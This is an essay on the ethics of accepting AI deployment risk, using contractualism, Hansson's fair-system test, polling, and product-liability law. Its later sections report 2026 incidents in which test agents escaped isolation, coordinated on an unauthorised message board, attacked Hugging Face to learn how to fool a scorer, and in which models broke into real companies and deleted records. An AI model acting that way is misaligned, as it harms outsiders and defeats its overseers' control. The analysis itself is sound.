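T. M. Scanlon's contractualism compares individuals' complaints one by one instead of adding them together. An act is right if it follows a principle that no one could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists save Ann because each headache is a much weaker complaint than her death.

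Risk makes these comparisons difficult because a person's complaint before the event can differ greatly from their complaint afterwards. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, takes the view called ex ante contractualism, which judges risks by people's prospects beforehand. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

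Rüger shows the reasoning for one child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Ann's prospects are:

vaccine that paralyses a leg = 8

vaccine that may fail = 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the vaccine that may fail, and the same is true for every other child. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctors can truthfully tell each family that they did what was best for their child. Frick would reject a third vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom the doctors can already name, because those children would have no chance of being protected.

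On this view, the developer in the example may release its system because each user expects a $50 benefit for a $10 risk, so nobody has a complaint. Rüger objects that this makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he kills the one in the weak box or injures the other 25, leaving each of them with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain attacks the weak box and 9.52 if he attacks the others. If you judge by these prospects, you should let him kill the hostage in the weak box, even though the only change is that you don't know who it is.

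Similarly, releasing a medical chatbot that is dangerous only to people with a rare allergy could be easier to justify while the developer doesn't know who they are. Frick partly avoids this result because he excuses such ignorance only when finding out would be unreasonably expensive. A developer therefore can't make a release permissible by skipping a cheap test.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a different problem for ex ante contractualism, which can't explain why people harmed by useful but risky activities deserve compensation. If the release was fair to everyone beforehand, it is unclear what the ten families can complain about, yet most people think they are entitled to compensation.

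Other contractualists, called ex post contractualists, judge a risky act by its outcomes. At least one user will almost certainly die, and dying gives someone a far stronger complaint than losing a $50 benefit. On this view the release is wrong, however many people would have benefited. By the same reasoning, air travel is wrong too, and so is the vaccine that may fail. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that principles that truly avoid adding up different people's gains and losses work only in a few odd cases, and would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

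*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two approaches as a basic dilemma. Judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by prospects may amount to cost-benefit analysis. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his mind, partly because of Frick's work. Rüger would keep a modified version of the outcome approach.

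### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks what can override it. A greater total benefit isn't enough, because the benefit may go to someone else. Requiring a greater benefit for the person at risk is too strict, because it would rule out a stranger's drive across Stockholm, which puts pedestrians at risk without benefiting them.

Drivers put pedestrians at risk, but those pedestrians may drive too. If everyone may impose the same small risk on everyone else, and everyone gains as a result, each person has a reason to accept it. People can also exchange different risks. One factory may pollute your street to make something you never buy, while another pollutes a distant town to make something you use every day. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole system of risk-taking benefits each person.

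Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, because a system could benefit the workers who do all the dangerous jobs only slightly while benefiting everyone else greatly. In his final version, exposing a person to a risk is permissible only if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...". Whoever imposes the risk then has to justify exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, and can't just show that the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

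Imposing the risk on the ten million users probably passes this test, since each user's benefit is five times the expected harm. Whether the release is permissible would still depend on how much the developer earns from it and whether a cheap safeguard could have halved the deaths.

The test's weakness is that Hansson doesn't specify where a system begins and ends. Almost any product passes if the system is modern technology as a whole, because nearly everyone is better off with it, but if the system is a single chatbot, anyone who never uses chatbots can object. Even under the broad definition, a hermit who wants nothing from modern life could block the whole system, which brings back the problem of the driver who needs everyone's permission. Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal and says it needs more detail.

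### When the people at risk gain nothing

In another version of the example, the users still gain $50 each, but the one-in-a-million risk of death falls on ten million other people, who get nothing from the system. The expected number of deaths is still ten. In a third version, the same risk falls on a billion such people, and the expected number of deaths is 1,000.

| How to judge the release | Users bear the risk | Ten million outsiders bear it | A billion outsiders bear it |
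|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up benefits and harms | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Rights, with compensation for risk | Permissible | Permissible if each outsider gets about $10 | Permissible only with $10 billion in payments |
| Contractualism, by prospects | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Contractualism, by outcomes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hansson's fair system | Permissible if the terms are fair | Wrong, unless outsiders gain elsewhere in the system | Wrong, with the same exception |

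Adding up does not distinguish between the first two cases, which is what Hansson dislikes about it. But it counts deaths, so it rules out the release that kills 1,000 people.

Contractualism judged by prospects permits the release because it compares complaints one person at a time. Each user would lose $50 if the developer withheld the system, while each outsider would bear a risk worth $10 if the developer released it. The user therefore has the stronger complaint, however many outsiders there are. This result is more surprising because a theory meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the majority lets ten million people gain at the expense of a billion. The theory's defenders could reply that a complaint about harm should count for more than one about a missed benefit, but in this example it would have to count for more than five times as much.

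Hansson's rule and the rights view give the most sensible answers here because both take into account that the outsiders get nothing. They are also fairly compatible, since paying the outsiders is one way to make the arrangement benefit them, though a payment of $10 billion would be 20 times what the users gain. Hansson's rule is vague about the system, but that weakness is easier to accept than a rule that forbids aviation or gives no weight to a billion people.

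### Consent and the veto

Consent can make it permissible to impose a serious risk, but a developer is unlikely to get it from everyone a release puts at risk. A surgeon may do something very dangerous to a patient who understands the operation and agrees to it, and each patient can refuse without stopping anyone else's operation. In the example, the developer would need all ten million people to agree. If each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance that they would all agree would be about 1 in 22,000.

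Hansson points out that everyone could use such a veto against everyone else. You could stop me from driving, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, until we had "a society of stalemates". In later work on informed consent, which Häggström applies to AI, Hansson argues that anything weaker than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people who disagree still can't opt out. He also thinks that asking for consent involves people too late. Once the developer has designed the system, people can only accept or reject it, even if they would have preferred a third option.

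Some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, so nobody has to be contacted. Hansson doubts that this gives a definite answer. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would protect themselves against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their average prospects. People who reasoned as Harsanyi expected would accept the one-in-a-million risk of death for $50, but people who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would refuse it.

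Collective consent is more practical. An elected legislature could set a risk tolerance, or a regulator answerable to it could approve particular releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests consulting the public when setting limits on AI risk. Aviation already has risk limits, which are set by regulators rather than by manufacturers or a vote of passengers. American regulators require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

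A vote gives a decision some authority but doesn't make it fair. If six million people would benefit from a system and four million would bear its risks, the six million can win every vote. Majority approval therefore also needs something like Hansson's condition to protect the people who lose. National votes also leave out most of the people affected by a model released worldwide. Both problems also arise in other areas of politics, and neither is a good reason to let the developer decide alone.

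### What risks the public would accept

Pollsters have probably asked Americans about AI more often than anyone else, and most Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

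The best evidence on premise 5 comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that September survey, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed the idea. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Among four policy options, 30% chose having companies stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose having them slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

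Pollsters rarely ask people to give something up, but Public First did in a survey for the American news site Politico, which Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) describes. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its choice of American polls deserves some suspicion. According to its report, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. A pause in building more advanced systems was favoured by 48%, while 31% wanted to continue, and 78% thought there was at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity.

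All of these surveys took place during a public argument about extinction, and opinions may change when the news does. But Americans were already wary of AI before that argument. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that most Americans thought developers should either never build expert-level AI or build it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, hardly changed since March.

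The surveys don't measure what probability of death or disaster people would tolerate, so they don't provide a numerical limit. They also mostly cover AI in general, whereas a developer has to justify a particular release. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer, because its respondents judged one use, generative AI for resolving legal conflicts, and explained the trade-offs behind their answers. They rated the severity of the risks at 3.02 on average on a five-point scale, and thought the risks would affect many people.

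Research on driverless cars suggests that people would set a high standard. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews experiments in which people found automated cars acceptable only if they were much safer than human drivers. One reason is that most people rate themselves as better than average drivers, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver doesn't seem like an improvement to them. People are also angrier when a machine causes harm than when a person causes the same harm.

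Some of this is a mistake, since most drivers can't be much better than average. A government that followed public opinion exactly might keep a life-saving car off the road. But the preference for independent standards doesn't depend on that mistake, because people can be wrong about the size of a risk and still be entitled to a say in who imposes it on them.

### The risk of holding back

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, under which governments must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, is paralysing because every option, including inaction, carries risks. A government that delays a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. The principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook the rest.

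Suppose the system in the example also gives medical advice that would save 30 of its ten million users. Withholding the system would avoid ten deaths but allow 30 others, and nobody would ever know who those 30 people were. A critic who demands the consent of everyone at risk from the release should therefore also consider the people at risk from the delay, who were not asked for their consent either.

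This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that delay does no harm, but it is weaker as a defence of the developer's right to decide. Most people think that harming someone is worse than failing to provide a benefit, and a company that hasn't released a product hasn't exposed anyone to it. Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule have argued that governments can't rely on this distinction, because they are responsible for what they allow as well as for what they do. That may be true of a regulator that bans a useful system, but private companies don't usually have a duty to protect the public by releasing new products.

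Sunstein also makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He favours some extra precaution against them, provided people consider the precaution's own downsides. His argument therefore best supports releasing systems whose harms are limited and measurable. If releasing a system and withholding it both carry risks, the people who would bear those risks have a claim to take part in either decision.

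### Users and outsiders

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) distinguishes three roles a person can have in relation to a risk, which are being exposed to it, benefiting from it and making the decision. It treats some combinations of these roles as ethically suspect. Someone who chooses to use a browser agent has all three roles to some extent. A friend whose private messages are in that user's mailbox is only exposed. The developer makes the main decision and earns the money, but has little to lose if a stranger reads the friend's messages.

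A user's choice to accept a risk can justify exposing them to a good deal of it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which discusses when AI developers are to blame for the risks their agents take, holds that users who select a level of risk take on some responsibility for it. But users must know about the failure and have a real alternative for this to apply. An employee whose company makes her use the agent has little choice about the risk. A user's consent also doesn't cover risks to other people, such as a friend, just as a passenger's consent to fast driving doesn't cover pedestrians.

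According to the same work, a developer is negligent if it doesn't test its agent properly, and reckless if it knows about a risk and takes inadequate precautions, like someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes. Since a developer by definition knows about an uncontrolled failure mode, releasing the system without adequate precautions would be reckless. The work gives no general rule for how much risk is too much, and notes that ordinary driving is reasonable even though it endangers others.

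Hansson's test suggests that the developer should first reduce the risk to outsiders, for example by stopping the agent from forwarding other people's messages without approval. The developer should then be able to explain what outsiders get in return for the remaining risk. HSE's stricter limit for the public than for workers reflects a similar idea. An outsider who also uses AI agents may gain enough from the general practice to make the exchange fair, but someone who avoids them may not, and is owed better protection or compensation.

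If a system could cause a global catastrophe, even people who avoid the product are at risk. The developer's staff share that risk, which makes the arrangement less one-sided but gives them no authority over anyone else. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that supporters of building artificial general intelligence must show that the risks are manageable, and that opponents shouldn't have to show the opposite. Häggström puts the same burden on developers. A user can accept the risk of a hijacked mailbox for the sake of convenience, but only some form of collective decision could authorise a company to risk everyone's life.

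## Who bears the harm when a released system fails

Critics of acceptable-risk arguments object that developers keep the gains from AI and shift the risk onto others. Whether this is true depends a good deal on who bears the risk. A business that builds a product on a developer's model has a contract and perhaps a lawyer, but a stranger whose messages are in someone else's mailbox has neither.

| Group | What it gains | What it can lose | How it can protect itself |
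|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, investment, knowledge for the next model | Repair costs, delays, lawsuits, trust | Change the design, test, withhold the system, limit its liability by contract, insure |
| Customer that deploys the system | A cheaper or better service | Data, reputation, compensation it owes its own users | Test the system, limit its access, negotiate terms, insure |
| User | Help with work, study or private problems | Money, privacy, health, occasionally life | Check the results, withhold access, stop using it |
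| Outsider | Nothing directly, perhaps a share of wider benefits | Much the same as the user | Ordinary precautions, and a lawsuit afterwards |

The groups are not always distinct. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a suit by a North Carolina couple who allege that Google's chatbot, Gemini, coached their 13-year-old daughter in a suicide plot on a laptop from her school. The school had chosen the system, so the girl, though a user, may have had little more choice about it than an outsider.

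### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented harm to outsiders in 2026 came from testing, not from a public release. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. According to the company's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and credentials. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

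METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI later explained that the scorer lacked the check they were trying to get around, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

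METR took no payment, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July without naming the attacker, and OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July. In the meantime, Hugging Face was paying to investigate. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to review more than 17,000 actions.

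The breach also affected Hugging Face's customers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that the agents also breached four other services. When reporters asked Sam Altman whether there might be more, he said there could be.

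OpenAI bore some of the harm as well. It told a security conference that its investigation had used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Forlini notes that some of this money may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused training on its latest models and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million of computing power to help the platform's community build defences. When The Next Web's article came out, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. In *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026), Delangue describes "good conversations" with OpenAI, though Novak thinks he was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a leading developer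 in court. The break-in evidently didn't ruin Hugging Face's business. Early in September, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (Nusca, 2026) reported the platform's sale to the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had also entered real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases, and the company added a fourth in September. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the setup had left it connected.

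| Model | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took credentials, reached several hundred rows of data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems |
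| Internal research model | The model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |

On 27 July, Anthropic told the organisations in the first three cases about the attacks, the earliest of which dated from April. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's own search, they might never have known they had a loss to recover.

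Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That diagnosis put much of the blame on the setup, which Anthropic shared with its testing partner, Irregular, but Anthropic wrote at the time that it would approach the repairs as if "the responsibility were ours alone". By September, Anthropic instead thought the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

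These cases don't show how often released models harm outsiders, because both companies had left off safeguards they use in their public products. OpenAI found afterwards that its production setup could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic thinks the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents.

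Leaving off some of these safeguards made sense, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack anything. That reason doesn't justify leaving off monitoring, which could have protected people outside the test without changing what the model did.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Users, or their families after a death, have brought most of the private lawsuits. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had cut short its safety tests to release the model sooner. In November, OpenAI responded that his death resulted from misuse of the product. It cited its rules against use for self-harm and use by minors without a parent's consent, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek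 help more than 100 times.

The later cases vary. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot fed his mania. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive.

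Some plaintiffs are suing over harm to people who weren't using the chatbot and couldn't have protected themselves by reading its terms of use. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

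State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, with claims that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold the CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want limits on self-improving models until someone can show that the models' values match human values.

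*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that "no system can be perfect", which is the first premise of the acceptable-risk argument. The company also points to parental controls, reminders to take a break and models adapted to a user's age, which it says many competitors lack. Of these points, only the measures are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, because the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT should never fail.

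In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later, it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The chatbot may have helped many of them, and some would have been in danger without it. But even a large total benefit wouldn't settle whether OpenAI wronged a particular teenager by leaving out a protection it could have added.

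Courts have only begun to decide who is legally responsible for the harm when a released AI system fails. A mother sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the suit go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

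### Contracts that move the cost

A developer's terms of service determine who pays for many ordinary losses. OpenAI's terms from December 2024 cap what it owes a user at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an agent and loses $5,000 when planted text hijacks it. OpenAI would owe at most $240, and the user would bear at least $4,760.

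Courts don't always enforce such terms. In California, for instance, a company can't use a contract to avoid responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate injury of others. The terms also don't bind people who never accepted them, so in principle outsiders have a better claim than users. But outsiders first have to discover that an AI system harmed them and work out whose it was.

Businesses get somewhat better terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their models produce. These indemnities move some of the cost back to the developer, but they don't cover a customer whose agent leaks medical records or deletes a client's files. OpenAI's 2023 business terms also required customers to cover OpenAI's losses from claims about applications the customers built.

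The business that deploys a chatbot may also be liable to its users for the chatbot's errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rightly rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, since the airline had chosen the chatbot and could check what it told people.

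### Warnings and the moral crumple zone

Developers also ask users to supervise. OpenAI has advised users of its browser agent to stay logged out where possible and to check every request for confirmation. The advice is sensible, but few people can stay that attentive. Suppose a user approves 50 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. On average she will see a harmful one every 200 days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones, and if she misses it, she will be recorded as having approved it.

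The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares it with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, blame may fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, made fatal mistakes, and public accounts concentrated on those mistakes.

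The 2018 Uber crash is an even closer fit. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the pedestrian's death, but charged the test driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some of the blame because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against inattentive drivers. Courts can divide blame in such cases, as the Florida jury did when it held Tesla a third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash.

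A warning is fair when the user can act on it with reasonable effort. Telling a lawyer to look up the cases a chatbot cites is fair, since lawyers already know how to do this. Telling a user to watch for attacks hidden in web pages is mostly unfair, because the agent reads text the user may never see. A user who ignores a warning may also endanger people who never received it.

### Insurers draw back

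Insurance could spread these losses among many businesses, and insurers could charge more for dangerous uses. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

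Insurers worry most that many losses will happen at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 shops against fire because they seldom burn on the same day. If those shops all use the same AI model, one fault can produce 10,000 claims in an afternoon.

If a small company's insurance policy excludes AI failures, the company must pay for the harm its agent causes, and may not have enough money to compensate the people harmed. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate AI cover, so the exclusions may be a step towards pricing the risk properly. Until then, insurers' reluctance to take on much of this risk is a reason to doubt developers who call it well understood.

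### When a safer design was available

Negligence law can move the cost back to whoever failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the size of the loss.

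In the hotel example, an approval step reduced successful hijacks from five a day to one, which prevents 1,460 a year. If the step costs $300,000 a year in slower service and the average hijack costs its victim $500, then

cost of the step = $300,000

harm prevented = 1,460 × $500 = $730,000

so leaving it out is negligent. With an average loss of $100, the step would prevent only $146,000 of harm, and the formula would excuse the developer. The British rule of "as low as reasonably practicable" might still require the step, because a cost of about twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

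Risk transfer can make a system more dangerous, as well as less fair to those it harms, because it reduces the developer's financial incentive to prevent losses. Suppose half of all victims notice the hijack, two in five of those trace it to the agent, and half of those recover their money. The developer then pays for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of the losses. The approval step costs the developer $300,000 and saves it $73,000, so a developer that considers only its own accounts won't add the step. It would do so only if it expected to pay for at least 41% of the losses.

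Under a widely used American product liability rule, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A warning doesn't excuse leaving out a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. In some cases, California goes further and requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. This is close to asking a developer to prove premise 2. California's Supreme Court also extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969, partly because they can't inspect a product or choose a safer one.

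These rules can apply even to a failure that nobody knows how to prevent entirely, because plaintiffs need only identify a feasible design that would have made it less likely. In the self-harm cases, that design might end a conversation that has become dangerous or alert a parent. Both measures could also do harm, for example by cutting off someone who has nobody else to talk to or by telling an abusive parent. A jury would have to weigh those risks.

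In the Hugging Face case, it is unusually clear what OpenAI could have done differently. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that guardrails it already used in its products would have detected the incident. American courts usually don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, to avoid discouraging companies from making them, but these guardrails existed before the incident. OpenAI also can't easily blame the agents, because since January 2026 California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

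A new European directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Companies can't use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. It compensates only individuals, so a business in Hugging Face's position would need some other legal claim.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

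OpenAI's own account gives some support for this. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team there had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some signals should have prompted an earlier response. Knowing that agents sometimes get out isn't quite the same as foreseeing that hundreds would attack another company, and the court may have to decide how specific the warning had to be.

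Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, outsiders had much less information about the risk than the company that created it. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The state is relying on two laws. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of them, the total would be

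80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is a tenth of the lowest estimate for OpenAI's own investigation. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. But such penalties go to the government, so they wouldn't pay Hugging Face or its customers for anything.

The second law concerns public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that a whole community shares. Californian local governments used it against lead paint makers and obtained a $305 million settlement, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend that state's version to opioid sales. It is therefore uncertain whether the law would cover AI tests. It appeals to Bonta because a judge could order OpenAI to remove the danger before it harms anyone else. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, according to *California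 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. The objection has some merit as a question of fairness between companies, especially since Anthropic's models had entered real systems too. But outsiders are no safer when several companies expose them to the same risk.

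### What developers pay and give in return

Developers also bear some of the harm. OpenAI spent resources on its investigation and its pause, and Anthropic searched about 481 million records after its first review missed an incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes Anthropic made that month. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test its models without safeguards against cyberattacks. Both companies also published embarrassing details that their victims were unlikely to uncover themselves. A law that heavily punished every disclosure might discourage future ones.

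The public also gets some benefit in return for the risk. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that models with advanced cyber abilities can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this argument. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. But the American models that might have helped refused its requests. The special access that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer defenders helps only organisations that have it before an attack.

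These benefits also don't reliably go to the people who bear the losses. Better security software may protect a company after an agent has exposed its data, but it doesn't return the data. A developer that wants to count such benefits in its favour could offer free protection to the organisations its tests put at risk, which is roughly what Delangue asked for.

### Where the objection holds

The objection is weakest for large businesses that deploy AI. They can test a system, bargain over the contract and choose another supplier. If they still accept the risk, they probably expect to profit from it. The objection is stronger for a small firm that must accept standard terms and can't buy insurance.

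How much of the risk a user has accepted depends on the person and the harm. An adult who knows that an agent can be hijacked and still gives it access to her email account has accepted much of the risk, even if the $100 cap seems stingy. A teenager in a crisis hasn't meaningfully accepted it, and neither has an employee whose boss requires her to use the agent. In these cases, the developer knows much more about the danger than the user does and can do more to reduce it.

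The objection is strongest for outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic exposed other organisations to a risk they had neither accepted nor known about, without monitoring that could have reduced it. OpenAI then bore substantial costs, so it didn't transfer the whole loss, but it did so after the harm and decided how much to spend. Larger damages awards alone wouldn't fix this, because victims who haven't noticed an intrusion can't sue over it. Requiring developers to search the records of risky tests and promptly tell anyone affected would help victims more, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can do this.

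## What would show that a risk has been reduced

Critics of acceptable-risk arguments also object that developers call the remaining risk acceptable without proving that they have reduced it. OpenAI, for example, published no figure for the remaining risk when it judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient. Anthropic told victims about a failure, which helps them recover from it but doesn't make the next one less likely.

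### Disclosing, monitoring, reducing and limiting

Developers can disclose a known failure, monitor for it, make it rarer, or keep the harm below a stated limit. People often confuse these four responses.

OpenAI disclosed a failure when its head of security called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The disclosure was honest and helped any customer who then stayed logged out of their bank, but it didn't stop existing attacks from working.

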